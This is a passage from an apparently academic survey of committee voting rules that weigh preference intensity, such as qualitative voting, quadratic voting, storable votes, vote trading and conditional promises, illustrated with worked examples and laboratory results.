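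With two members and two proposals, a member who cares more about one proposal should put all her votes on it. If the two members disagree about both proposals, whoever casts more votes on one casts fewer on the other, so either each member wins one proposal or both proposals are tied. A member therefore only has to make sure that if she wins one, it is the one she cares about more.

We can compare this with storable votes in the uniform case, where two members closed three-eighths of the gap between majority rule and the first best. A member's more important proposal has an average intensity of 2/3, and the other 1/3. Her chance of success is 7/8 on the first and 5/8 on the second. Counting her intensity whenever she gets her way, she expects

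7/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 1/3 = 0.792,

compared with 0.75 under majority rule and 0.833 in the first best. Qualitative voting closes half the gap. It does better because she knows both valuations before she uses any votes.

Hortala-Vallve proves a stronger result for a simpler case, in which each intensity is equally likely to be 1 or a smaller number θ. With two members and two proposals, no rule that treats all members alike and all proposals alike can give the members a higher ex ante payoff, given their incentive to misreport intensities.

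With three members, qualitative voting is again the best possible rule if θ is at most 1/3. If θ is above 1/2, majority rule is best, because two members with weak preferences then have more at stake together than one with strong preferences. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the first best would let a lone member with strong preferences win, but members' incentives make that impossible.

Hortala-Vallve illustrates the three-member case with a religious association that must take a position on human cloning and on stem cells. One faction mildly favours both. Another strongly opposes cloning but accepts stem cells, and the third strongly opposes stem cells but accepts cloning. Under majority rule, both pass by two to one. Under qualitative voting, the first faction splits its votes and each of the others casts all its votes against the practice it strongly opposes, so both fail.

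The three-member result also depends on the tie-breaking rule. If a coin toss settled every tied vote, majority rule would do better. As with storable votes, there is another equilibrium in which everyone splits their votes evenly and the results match those of majority rule.

### Pairs of students with opposed interests

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, tested the scheme on 162 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. The students played 50 rounds in changing pairs. The two members of a pair disagreed on every issue, and each had six votes to spread over two, three or six issues. A student's valuations always added up to 600 euro cents.

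The table gives total earnings on a scale from 0, for a coin toss on every issue, to 100, for the first best. The last two columns show what the students would have earned under simpler behaviour. In the first of these, they choose at random among the vote splits that never put fewer votes on a more valuable issue. In the second, they honestly rank the issues, and each issue goes to whoever ranks it higher.

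| Issues | Students | Equilibrium | Random, in the right order | Honest ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 81 | 71 | 74 |
| 3 | 87 | 97 | 74 | 84 |
| 6 | 90 | 98 | 75 | 93 |

With two issues, about 40 percent of choices in the first round followed the equilibrium strategy of putting all six votes on the more valuable issue. By the last round, almost 90 percent did. With more issues, equilibrium play never exceeded 48 percent of choices in any round with three issues, or 67 percent with six. But participants put fewer votes on a more valuable issue in only about 4 percent of choices, and the random column shows that avoiding this mistake is enough to secure most of the gain.

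These scores are much higher than the 37 percent that pairs achieved with storable votes, but the two experiments are not comparable, because in this one the students saw all their valuations in advance and both members of a pair always had the same total at stake. An equal budget suits that situation perfectly. We can also learn little about committees from this experiment, because in a pair no member can rely on an ally's votes.

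### A quota on strong claims

A member who puts all her votes on one proposal reveals which one matters most to her and nothing about the rest. Jackson and Sonnenschein instead have each member state a valuation for every decision, and the committee chooses the option with the larger reported total. To prevent exaggeration, members must report each possible valuation as often as its probability implies.

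The two members whose valuations are −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability would both always claim the higher intensity if they faced only one decision. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's extended version of the paper, members can vote for or against each proposal as they like, but must mark exactly half of the decisions as important. With four decisions, each member marks two. A marked decision counts as an intensity of 2 and an unmarked one as 1.

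| Decision | First member's valuation | Second member's valuation | First best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | Passes |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | Passes |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | Fails |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | Either |

The first member feels strongly about two decisions and can report honestly, but the second feels strongly about three and has to leave one unmarked. She doesn't know the first member's valuations, so she chooses which one at random. If she leaves decision 2 or 3 unmarked, a coin toss settles it. If she leaves decision 4 unmarked, the first member wins it, which makes no difference to the total. The pair's expected payoff is therefore 7.5 or 8 points. The first best is 8, and majority rule, which would toss a coin on all four decisions, yields 6.5.

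The second member has no reason to mark decision 1 instead of one that she cares about more. As far as she knows, the other member is equally likely to have marked any decision. A mark helps her only if they disagree, which happens half the time. When they do, it raises her chance of winning from 0 to 1/2 if the other member has also marked the decision, and from 1/2 to 1 if not. A mark therefore adds 1/4 to her chance of success on any decision, which is worth 1/2 where her intensity is 2 and 1/4 where it is 1.

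The remaining errors come from members who feel strongly about too many or too few decisions. These errors become rarer as the series gets longer, because the share of decisions a member feels strongly about tends to settle near one-half. The next table shows how often the committee chooses the wrong option when the members disagree and only one of them feels strongly. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate the figure for two decisions, and the same method gives the others.

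| Decisions | Chance of the wrong option | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority rule) | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 63% |
| 16 | 10% | 80% |
| 100 | 4% | 92% |

The loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss disappears in the limit for any number of members and any finite number of options per decision. The target rule must be efficient ex ante, meaning that no other rule would raise one member's expected payoff without lowering another's. Their argument about incentives supposes that a member could gain by swapping her reports on two decisions. The swap would not affect the other members on average, because they would still face the same mix of reports from her. The committee could then improve the target rule by building the swap into it,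 which contradicts the assumption that the rule was efficient.

### What the designer has to know

The general version sets a quota for each valuation, including its sign. With four decisions, each member would have to report −2, −1, 1 and 2 exactly once, so a member who opposed all four proposals would have to claim to favour two of them. The chance that a member's true valuations fit the quota is only 24/256, or about 9 percent.

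Jackson and Sonnenschein originally stated that there is an equilibrium in which members lie as rarely as the quota allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel correct this in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (2022). Suppose a member's true valuations are 2, 2, 1 and −1. She could satisfy the quota with one lie, by reporting −2 on a proposal she badly wants. She would do better to report 2, 1, −1 and −2, which takes three lies but keeps the proposals in the right order. Ball and colleagues show that with k possible valuations, members may lie up to k − 1 times as often as necessary. The share of lies still falls to zero as the number of decisions grows, so the main result holds.

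How well the quota works depends on how accurately the designer knows how often members feel strongly. If members feel strongly about one decision in ten and the quota is one-half, four out of every five marks will go to decisions they hardly care about. The designer must also be able to assume that each member's valuations follow the same distribution on every decision and are independent of the other members' valuations.

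The independence assumption is a serious problem for a committee with parties. With three or more members, a group could coordinate its reports, so Jackson and Sonnenschein add a test. If some members' reports do not look independent of one another, the rule replaces them with random ones. Over a long series of decisions, two allies who honestly agreed on everything would fail this test. The general version is therefore unsuitable for a committee with a systematic minority.

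Two members can avoid specifying a distribution by ranking the decisions, as in the last column of the students' table. With K decisions and uniform intensities, the decision a member ranks in place r from the bottom has an average intensity of r/(K + 1). If the members disagree about it, she wins with probability (r − 1/2)/K. On average, ranking closes 1 − 1/K of the gap, which is half with two decisions, three-quarters with four and 90 percent with ten. Each step up in rank raises her chance of winning by the same amount, so she should give the highest ranks to the decisions she cares about most. With more than two members, the committee must also decide how many points each rank is worth, and the best choice again depends on the distribution.

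### Why the square of the number of votes?

Quadratic voting lets members buy votes on a decision at a rising price. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. In the original scheme, members pay in money, and the committee divides each member's payment equally among the others.

To see why the price is a square, suppose every additional vote has the same chance p of changing the result. A member with intensity v who buys x votes gains pvx on average and pays x². She should keep buying until the next small fraction of a vote costs as much as it is worth. The benefit rises at the rate pv and the cost at the rate 2x, so

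x = pv/2.

A member who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If p is also the same for all members, each side's votes are proportional to its total intensity, and the committee reaches the first best.

Other pricing rules do not have this property. If each vote cost the same, she would buy either none or as many as she could. If x votes cost x³, she would buy votes in proportion to the square root of her intensity, so members with strong preferences would have too little influence. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, credit Lalley and Weyl with proving in 2018 that only a quadratic price leads to the first-best outcome when everyone agrees on the chance that another vote will change the result.

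Paying for votes with money gives wealthy members an advantage, so Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested in 2017 giving every voter the same number of credits to use on several referenda. Georgescu and colleagues formally define a fixed-budget rule for an election with one winner and several possible outcomes. With separate yes-or-no proposals, too, the squares of a member's votes cannot add up to more than her credits.

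The five-member example is a best case for the scheme. Suppose each member has 14 credits. A supporter can cast 3, 2 and 1 votes on the three proposals, because 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and an opponent can cast 1, 2 and 3. The vote totals are then 9 to 2, 6 to 4 and 3 to 6, which match the totals of the members' intensities. The committee passes proposals 1 and 2, rejects proposal 3 and reaches the first best of 21 points.

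Under qualitative voting, every vote uses the same number of credits, so a member who thinks she is equally likely to be pivotal on every proposal puts all her votes on the one she cares about most. If the credits used on a proposal instead equal the square of the votes cast on it, she has a reason to spread her votes, because three votes on one proposal use as many credits as single votes on nine proposals.

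### Why the argument fails in a small committee

The derivation assumed that the chance p was the same for every vote. This is a reasonable approximation in a large electorate, because a few more votes hardly change how close the result is likely to be. It is less reasonable in a committee of five, where one member's votes are a large part of the total.

Suppose a member thinks that, without her, the vote on a proposal is equally likely to be tied or to go against her side by four votes. Her first vote breaks the tie. The second and third gain nothing, the fourth turns the defeat into a tie, and the fifth turns it into a win. As her intensity rises, she buys one vote over a wide range of intensities and then jumps straight to five, instead of buying votes in proportion to her intensity.

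A member's chance of being pivotal also differs from one proposal to another. With a fixed budget, she should buy votes in proportion to her intensity multiplied by that chance, so she will neglect an important proposal whose result is already clear. For the same reason, a single bonus vote may reveal nothing about intensity. Casella and colleagues point out in their study of student elections that, if contests differ only in how popular the candidates are, every voter should use the bonus vote in the contest that looks closest.

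In the five-member example, proposal 1 passes by nine votes to two, so a supporter can withdraw her three votes without changing the result. Suppose two supporters do this and each cast three votes on proposal 3. They now use 13 credits each. Proposal 3 passes by seven votes to six, and proposal 1 still passes by three to two. The majority again wins every proposal, at least until the opponents notice that proposal 1 has only three votes in its favor.

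Georgescu and colleagues consider such collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting, with or without a budget. Each extra vote on a proposal takes more credits than the last, so a bloc whose members agree on how to use their credits gets more votes for them than a member acting alone. One member needs 36 credits to cast six votes on a proposal, but two members who cast three each need only 18 between them. In a committee of three to nine, where colleagues know one another and can easily coordinate, this is a strong reason to prefer a simpler budget.

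### The price of a strategy-proof rule

In all these schemes, a member's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. A strategy-proof rule would avoid this, but Hortala-Vallve's theorem on linked decisions shows that if such a rule always adopts an option that everyone prefers, its outcome can depend only on which side each member takes on each proposal, not on how strongly she feels. The theorem covers any finite number of yes-or-no decisions on which members can have any valuations.

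Like storable votes, quotas and qualitative voting fall outside the theorem because they are not strategy-proof in general. There can also be exceptions when members never all agree. For example, if two members always disagree about two issues, each does best to put all their votes on the issue that matters more to them, whatever they believe about the other's priorities. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result is consistent with the theorem because it requires honesty to be a good strategy only on average and reaches the first best only in the limit.

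If the committee gives up the guarantee that unanimous wishes prevail, strategy-proof rules that respond to intensity do exist, and Hortala-Vallve describes one that uses a lottery. It scales each member's valuations so that their squares add up to 1. A supporter in the five-member example, with valuations of 3, 2 and 1, divides each by √14 and gets 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27. An opponent gets −0.27, −0.53 and −0.80. For each proposal, the committee adds up the scaled valuations, divides by twice the number of members and adds 1/2. The result is the probability that the proposal passes. For proposal 1, it is

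1/2 + (3 × 0.80 − 2 × 0.27)/10 = 0.69.

Proposals 2 and 3 pass with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.42.

The rule amounts to fixed-budget quadratic voting with a lottery instead of a count. Each additional vote changes the probability of passing by the same amount, an assumption that failed in a small committee but holds here by design. A member does best to divide her votes in proportion to her valuations, whatever the others do.

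The rule gets honest reports, but its lottery makes the outcome worse. The expected total in the example is 16.7 points, compared with 18 under majority rule and 21 in the first best. If all five members had the supporters' valuations, proposal 3 would still fail 37 percent of the time. Few committees would accept a rule that could reject a proposal everyone wanted.

Strategy-proof rules can use only the relative sizes of a member's valuations. Hortala-Vallve shows that a committee could therefore run any of these rules by giving each member one divisible point to spread over the decisions.

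### Charging only the winners

*Storable Votes with a Pay-as-You-Win Mechanism*, by Arturo Macías, keeps the rule that each vote cast uses up one vote from a member's budget, but lets members on the losing side keep the votes they cast. All members start with the same number of votes, which they can divide into fractions. After each decision, the committee takes the votes cast for the winning option and shares them out equally among all members.

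Suppose each member of the five-member committee starts with six votes and casts as many votes on each proposal as her intensity.

| Proposal | Votes in favour | Votes against | Result | Each supporter then has | Each opponent then has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | Passes | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Passes | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Fails | 5.2 | 7.2 |

After the first vote, for example, the supporters give up nine votes between them, and every member gets 1.8 back. The committee reaches the first best. By the time it votes on proposal 3, the two opponents have 18 votes and the three supporters have 12, so the supporters could not pass it even if they cast all their votes. A minority that keeps losing gains power until the majority can no longer outvote it.

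Macías argues that members will also be more willing to support options that are likely to lose, since only winners pay. Another advantage over quadratic voting is that the price per vote does not rise, so a group cannot get cheaper votes by spreading them over several members. *Storable Votes with a Pay-as-You-Win Mechanism* compares his rule with ordinary storable votes in simulations of two players who face a random series of issues, and reports that charging only the winners improved on a version with a fixed number of votes.

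Readers objected that members could gain by abstaining strategically. If a proposal seems certain to pass, a supporter can save her votes and let others use theirs. If one supporter of proposal 1 cast no votes, it would still pass by six votes to two. She would spend nothing, receive 1.2 of the votes her two allies gave up, and have 7.2 votes left instead of 4.8. If all three supporters did the same, the proposal they want most would fail by two votes to none.

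One commenter replied that holding back votes could be desirable because it leaves decisions to the members who care most about them. That is a good answer when the member who holds back cares little, but here all three supporters have an intensity of 3, and each is trying to get the others to use their votes on something all three want.

Two players on opposite sides cannot free-ride on each other in this way, so two-player simulations cannot show how serious the problem is. It could be serious in a committee of three to nine, where most decisions have several members on the same side. Ordinary storable votes also tempt members to rely on their allies, but a member who holds back does not receive a share of the votes her allies spend.

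### How much weight should a top priority carry?

A small committee's votes can overstate differences in intensity as well as ignore them. Suppose a ballot has two proposals, intensities are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and each member is equally likely to be on either side of each proposal. A member's top priority then has an average intensity of 2/3, twice the 1/3 average of her other proposal. Qualitative voting encourages her to put her whole budget on her top priority, which leaves the other proposal with no weight.

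With three members, a lone dissenter then wins when the proposal is her top priority but not the top priority of either other member. She gains 2/3 and they lose 1/3 each, so the total is the same as under majority rule. With five members, two with strong preferences can defeat three with weak ones, which raises the total. But one with a strong preference can also defeat four with weak ones. This lowers the total by twice as much but is half as likely, so the two effects cancel exactly. With seven or nine members, the same calculation gives a very small loss.

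A regular vote on each proposal plus one full bonus vote gives a member two votes on her top priority and one on the other, which matches the ratio of the average intensities. In a committee of five, two members with strong preferences can still defeat three with weak ones by four votes to three. A lone member now has only two votes against four and cannot win. With this ratio, the side with more votes always has the higher expected total intensity, so the result is never worse on average than under majority rule. With three members, a lone dissenter can at most tie, two votes to two, so if the side with more members wins ties, the outcomes are the same as under majority rule.

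This makes regular votes plus a single bonus vote a better choice than qualitative voting for a committee of three to nine with only a few proposals, unless members usually have one issue that matters far more to them than the rest. Casella and Sanchez's California survey suggests that the bonus vote is also easy to use. A quota on strong claims becomes more attractive when the committee has a dozen or more similar decisions to make and enough experience to know how often its members feel strongly. The quota should then limit only claims of intensity and let members vote freely for or against.

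## Can members do as well by trading votes with each other?

A member with a vote budget gains influence over one decision by giving up influence over another. She could also gain influence through vote trading, or logrolling, in which she gives a colleague her vote on one proposal in return for the colleague's vote on another. Buchanan and Tullock considered such trades central to majority voting and, like Coleman, expected them to improve the outcome.

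Members can sometimes do as well by trading votes. Suppose two members of a committee of three each favor a different proposal, worth 5 to its supporter and −1 to each of the others. Without trade, both proposals fail by two votes to one. If the two supporters swap votes, each controls two votes on her own proposal and both pass. Each trader gains 5 − 1 = 4 and the third member loses 2, so the total rises by 6.

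But the traders would make the same deal if the third member stood to lose 5 from each proposal instead of 1. She would then lose 10, and the total would fall by 2. A vote trade changes the result for the whole committee, and the traders have no reason to consider the other members' losses.

### A series of trades that leaves everybody worse off

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that these costs can outweigh the gains for every member, even though each trade benefits the two who make it. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, give their example with the following valuations:

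| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| B | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| D | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| E | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 3 | −4 |

Every proposal has two supporters, so without trade all six pass. Members 2 and 3 can do better by trading. Member 2 gives member 3 her vote on A in return for member 3's vote on B, and both proposals fail. Each loses a proposal worth 2 to her and avoids one worth −4 to her. Member 1 loses two proposals worth 3 each. Members 1 and 2 then make a similar trade on C and D, and members 1 and 3 on E and F.

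| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the trade on A and B | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the trade on C and D | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| After the trade on E and F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would have been better off if nobody had traded. But a member cannot protect herself by refusing to trade, because the other two can still trade with each other.

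Riker and Brams thought occasional trading was probably beneficial and the danger came from systematic trading. In this example, though, even the first trade lowers the total.

A chair can produce a similar result by combining proposals. Casella and Macé describe an example by Câmara and Eguia in which each of three members has a proposal worth 3 to her and −2 to each of the others. All three proposals fail if the committee votes on them separately. The chair splits each proposal in half and makes three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals. Every bill gives two members 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and takes 2 from the third, so all three pass and each member ends up with 3 − 4 = −1.

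### Storing votes compared with trading them

Casella compared storing votes with trading them in her original paper on storable votes. Members meet twice, and a trader exchanges a vote at one meeting for a vote at the other. A member who gains a vote at the first meeting is in effect borrowing from her future votes. To make the comparison fair, Casella lets members who store votes borrow too, by giving them both votes at the start to use at either meeting.

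With two members, trading votes gives the same result as storable votes. In the uniform case without discounting, a member wants to buy a vote if her intensity is above 1/2 and sell one if it is below. The two trade only if one is above 1/2 and the other below, and the buyer then has two votes and the seller none. With storable votes, the first member would likewise cast two votes and the second none. If both are on the same side of 1/2, they have equal numbers of votes under either method.

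With three members, the methods differ. The cutpoint is still 1/2, but a trade needs only two people. The buyer controls two of the three votes at the first meeting, and the seller controls two of the three at the second. The remaining member has one vote each time and can never affect the result. A trade takes place unless all three want to buy or all three want to sell, so trades happen three-quarters of the time.

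| | Storing | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at first meeting, intensity above 1/2 | 13/16 | 13/16 |
| Chance of success at first meeting, intensity below 1/2 | 10/16 | 9/16 |
| Chance that one member controls the second decision | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Members with weak preferences do better with storing because, when the other two feel strongly and disagree, those two cast two votes each and the tie-breaking rule lets the third member's preference decide. With trading, one of the two gets the third member's vote in a trade and wins outright.

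As before, a member's expected payoff at the first meeting is her average intensity multiplied by her chance of success minus 1/2. With storing, this gives

1/2 × 1/4 × (10/16 − 1/2) + 1/2 × 3/4 × (13/16 − 1/2) = 0.133.

With trading, 9/16 replaces 10/16 and the result is 0.125, the same as under majority rule. At the second meeting, a member who controls the decision expects 0.25 and the other two expect 0, so the average is 0.083, compared with 0.125 when nobody has control.

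| | First meeting | Second meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Storing | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.242 |
| Trading | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.219 |

Storing votes does slightly worse here than under Casella's original rule, which gave 0.2475, because a member who uses both votes at the first meeting has none left for the second.

In this committee of three, storing loses a little compared with majority rule, and trading loses about four times as much. Casella found the same ranking for every distribution of intensities she tried. She expects, but does not prove, that it holds in larger committees, because some members could still fail to find a trading partner. Her model also assumes that someone outside the committee enforces the trades. Otherwise, a buyer who owed a vote at the last meeting would refuse to hand it over.

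### Where a series of trades ends

Each trade changes which votes matter and can make new trades attractive, but Casella and Palfrey (2019) prove in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* that trading can always come to an end. In their model, each vote is like a paper ballot marked with the name of a proposal. A group trades if all its members would be better off if the committee voted immediately afterwards. Whatever the members' preferences, some finite series of such trades leads to a stable allocation, in which no group can gain by trading again.

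In every trade in the six-proposal example, each trader gives up a vote on a proposal where her intensity is 2 and receives one where it is 4. Casella and Palfrey score each member by multiplying the number of votes she holds on each proposal by her intensity and adding the results. Each member's score starts at 18 and rises by 2 whenever she trades. Trading has to stop because there are only three votes on each proposal, so no score can exceed 54.

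Scores can fall when larger groups trade, or when trades include votes that make no difference to the result. Some series of trades then keep returning to the same allocations. But if every possible trade always has some chance of happening next, the committee eventually reaches a stable allocation. If members trade only in pairs and exchange only the votes they need, every series of trades ends in a stable allocation.

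A stable allocation can still lead to a bad outcome. If only pairs can trade, rejecting all six proposals is stable, even though all three members would prefer to pass them all. The three could agree to undo their trades if they were allowed to trade as a group. Casella and Palfrey prove that when groups of any size can trade, a stable outcome is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one member better off without making another worse off.

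This is a weak guarantee, because trading can still lower the members' total. Suppose that after the trade on A and B, members 2 and 3 also trade on C and F. According to Casella and Macé, no group can then gain by trading further. Members 2 and 3 get 5 each and member 1 gets −8, so the total falls to 2, from 6 before any trading. Casella and Palfrey's theory uses only each member's ranking of the outcomes, so it cannot show whether trading raises or lowers the total.

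Buchanan and Tullock hoped that trade would lead to the Condorcet winner, the combination of results that a majority prefers to any other. But if a Condorcet winner exists, it is always the combination that the committee would choose by majority vote without trading. As Casella and Macé explain, Park's 1967 analysis implies this, because a majority would prefer to reverse any single decision that went against the majority's wishes. So trade can at best give the committee the results it would have had without trading. Casella and Palfrey show that trade does this when there are only three voters or two proposals, but not in general.

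In a laboratory experiment, Casella and Palfrey (*Trading Votes for Votes*, 2021) tested a version of the theory in which people trade in pairs. More than two-thirds of the final vote allocations were stable, and on average participants gained and gave up votes on the proposals the theory predicted. Individual trades fitted the theory less well. Many involved votes that could not change the result, often because participants were collecting votes on the proposals they valued most. They may have been guarding against later trades, which the theory assumes people ignore.

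### Why a market for votes has no ordinary price

Members could also sell their votes for money. In an ordinary market, the price settles where supply equals demand. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, study why this fails for votes. In their example, Ann and Alex favour a proposal with intensities 12 and 10, and Bob opposes it with intensity 30. The first best is to reject it. Bob has one vote and needs only one more, so at any price below 30 he wants to buy exactly one.

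- At a price below 10, neither Ann nor Alex will sell.
- Between 10 and 12, Alex will sell. But Ann's vote is then worthless, because Bob already has a majority, so she wants to sell too. There are two sellers and Bob wants only one vote.
- Above 12, both want to sell and Bob still wants only one vote.

No price makes the supply of votes equal the demand. Bob could make everyone better off by buying two votes at 13 each, since he would spend 26 to avoid a loss of 30. But he has no use for the second vote, so he would not buy it.

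Casella and colleagues find an equilibrium by letting members choose at random between buying and selling. Supply and demand then have to match only on average, and a rationing rule decides who gets to trade when they don't match. The member with the strongest preference tries to buy enough votes for a majority, the member with the second strongest either does the same or offers to sell, and everyone else offers to sell. If any trade takes place, one member controls the decision. Her preference is the strongest or second strongest, but the others combined may care much more. If the electorate is large enough, members' expected payoff is lower with the market than under majority rule.

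In that model, nobody knows which side the others are on. Casella and Macé also describe a 2014 analysis by Casella and Turban of a market with a known majority and minority. The member with the strongest preference on each side sometimes tries to buy a majority of votes, and the minority's buyer is more aggressive. As a result, the minority wins more often than in the first best. In a very large electorate, the minority wins about half the time, however small it is.

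An experiment with a majority of three and a minority of two supported these predictions. The minority won too often when individuals traded freely, and the total payoff fell below that of majority rule. When a leader bargained for each side, the total payoff was higher than under majority rule, although the minority won too rarely.

A go-between can prevent harmful trades but may also block good ones. In a model by Philipson and Snyder, a manager arranges a sale only if every majority member agrees, and divides the money equally among them. Suppose a minority of two has intensities of 4 each and a majority of three has intensities of 1, 1 and 5. The minority has more at stake in total, 8 against 7. But the third majority member will not accept less than 5, and the other two must receive the same amount, so the minority would have to pay 15, which is more than the 8 it would gain.

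### Cooperation without a contract

Members can also exchange support without agreeing to a trade. A member may vote for a proposal she dislikes because she expects her colleagues to do the same for her later. Macé and Treibich (2024), in *Repeated Majority Voting*, call this intertemporal logrolling and find that it can make majority voting much more efficient.

*A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which three members face an endless series of proposals. Popular proposals are worth 5 to one member, 1 to another and −3 to the third. Narrow proposals are worth 5 to one member and −1 to each of the others. Each member is equally likely to be in any of these positions. Both types are worth 1 per member on average, so the group does best by passing everything. If members vote for what they prefer, majority rule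 passes only the popular proposals and a unanimity rule passes none.

Suppose that members pass every proposal, but that if anyone breaks this pattern, all go back to voting for what they prefer. Suppose also that 80 percent of proposals are popular. Under majority rule, a member who accepts a narrow proposal loses 1 now but expects 1 instead of 0.8 from each later decision. The gain of 0.2 per decision makes up for the loss only if she values all later decisions together at least as much as five decisions today, which requires a discount factor of at least 5/6.

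Under unanimity, she may have to accept a loss of 3. But if cooperation broke down, no proposal would ever pass again, so cooperating is worth 1 per later decision. She will therefore cooperate if all future decisions together matter to her at least as much as three decisions today, which requires a discount factor of only 3/4 or more. If the discount factor is between 3/4 and 5/6, unanimity achieves the first best and majority rule does not.

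Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, argue that simple majority is no longer reliably the best quota when members make deals over several proposals. Unanimity does better in some of their simulations. One advantage of unanimity is that a member left out of a deal can veto it if it would harm her.

Laboratory experiments provide some evidence for cooperation of this kind. Casella and Macé cite experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which people voted on a series of issues and could see how the others had voted. Participants sometimes voted against their own interests, but approved early issues more often than later ones. We would expect this if people help others in the hope that the favour will be returned, since there is less time to return it towards the end.

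Macé and Treibich's model has no last meeting, so cooperation does not break down in this way. It also assumes that members can see one another's valuations and so know when a colleague is making a real sacrifice.

### A minority with nothing to trade

Neither kind of exchange helps a systematic minority. Riker and Brams noted that a trade can benefit both sides only if each gives up a pivotal vote. In the five-member example, every proposal passes by three votes to two, so each supporter's vote is pivotal and the opponents have no pivotal votes to offer. If a supporter gave up her vote on proposal 3, she would lose a proposal she wanted. In return, she could get only an extra vote on proposal 1 or 2, both of which would pass anyway.

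Repeated voting does not change this if the same three members are always in the majority. A supporter who let proposal 3 fail would lose 1 each time it came up, and the opponents could never repay her with a vote she needed. Macé and Treibich's result depends on all members being equally likely to be on the losing side. They suggest that parties might also learn to cooperate, but only if their preferences are similar enough in structure that each sometimes needs the other's help.

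With storable votes, the opponents can win some decisions without the supporters' consent. To get that consent, they would have to offer something other than votes, such as a benefit they promise to provide if proposal 3 fails.

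## How do promises that depend on the outcome express intensity?

A member can promise a colleague a benefit that falls due only if the committee makes the decision the member wants. Her promise reveals something about how strongly she cares about the outcome, because she has no reason to promise more than it is worth to her. Lazrak and Zhang ask which sets of promises would survive until the vote. They prove that if members can coordinate and cannot go back on their word, stable promises always exist and lead to the first-best outcome.

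### Promises first, then a vote

Their model covers a single decision with a fixed quota. Everyone knows everyone's valuation, and the status quo is worth 0 to each member. The committee goes through two stages:

1. Members promise one another benefits. Each promise names a recipient, an amount and the outcome on which it falls due.
2. Each member votes for the outcome that leaves her better off, counting the benefits she would receive and those she would owe.

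Suppose three members value a proposal at −3, 2 and 2 and decide by majority. Without promises, the proposal passes by two votes to one and member 1 loses 3. But member 1 could promise member 2 a benefit of 2.5 if the proposal fails. Member 2 would then get 2 if it passes and 2.5 if it fails, so member 2 would vote no and the proposal would fail. Member 1 would give up 2.5 instead of losing 3.

A member cannot refuse a promise, but she can cancel it by promising the same amount back. The model leaves out promises from outsiders and payments tied to how the recipient votes.

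Lazrak and Zhang assume that the valuations add up to more than 0, so passing the proposal is the first best. If the total is negative, the same reasoning applies with the two options swapped, and the important promises are those due if the proposal fails.

### Why promises unravel if members can withdraw them

In the committee with valuations of −3, 2 and 2, suppose each supporter promises member 1 a benefit of 1.5 if the proposal passes. Member 1 then breaks even, each supporter keeps 0.5, and all three vote yes. But because two votes are enough, either supporter could withdraw her promise before the vote and the proposal would still pass. If both withdraw, member 1 stands to lose 3 and will again try to buy member 2's support.

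Lazrak and Zhang prove that no set of promises in this committee is a Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no member can gain by changing her own promises alone. They consider every possible situation:

- **The proposal fails.** Promises only move benefits between members, so the committee as a whole still gains 1 from passing it. At least one member therefore prefers it to pass, and she can afford to promise the others enough to make them prefer it too.
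- **It passes and nobody owes anything.** Member 1 can promise one of the supporters enough to change her mind, as above.
- **It passes and somebody owes a benefit.** If all three members prefer it to pass, no single vote matters, and a member who owes something can withdraw her promise. If only two do, she can usually reduce it a little without changing the result. Once a supporter is exactly indifferent, the losing member can win her over with a tiny offer.

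Votes that no longer matter undermine a market for votes in much the same way. Under the model's rules, if members can withdraw promises freely, nobody ends up paying in any Nash equilibrium.

### Promises that need consent to cut

Lazrak and Zhang therefore assume that a member can add to her promises at any time before the vote but can reduce one only if its recipient agrees. The recipient will agree only if the new arrangement makes her better off.

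This assumption determines which groups can upset a set of promises. A blocking coalition is a group of members who can all gain by jointly changing the promises. It must include everyone who changes a promise and everyone whose promised benefits shrink. A strong equilibrium is a set of promises that no blocking coalition can upset. Lazrak and Zhang adapt this idea from a 1959 definition by the game theorist Robert Aumann.

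A blocking coalition always overturns the committee's decision, because it cannot gain otherwise. If the decision stayed the same, any gain would have to come at the expense of the other members. But they owe no more than before and are due to receive no less, so they cannot be worse off.

In the example, the promises collapsed when supporters could withdraw them freely, but they are a strong equilibrium when withdrawal requires consent. A supporter who owes member 1 a benefit of 1.5 cannot withdraw it, because member 1 would lose by agreeing.

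Lazrak and Zhang suggest that such a rule could develop as a norm in a committee whose divisions change from issue to issue, though they do not model this. Any member might be in the minority next time, so everyone has a reason to keep promises reliable. A majority that expects to win every vote has much less reason to respect the norm.

### Which promises are stable

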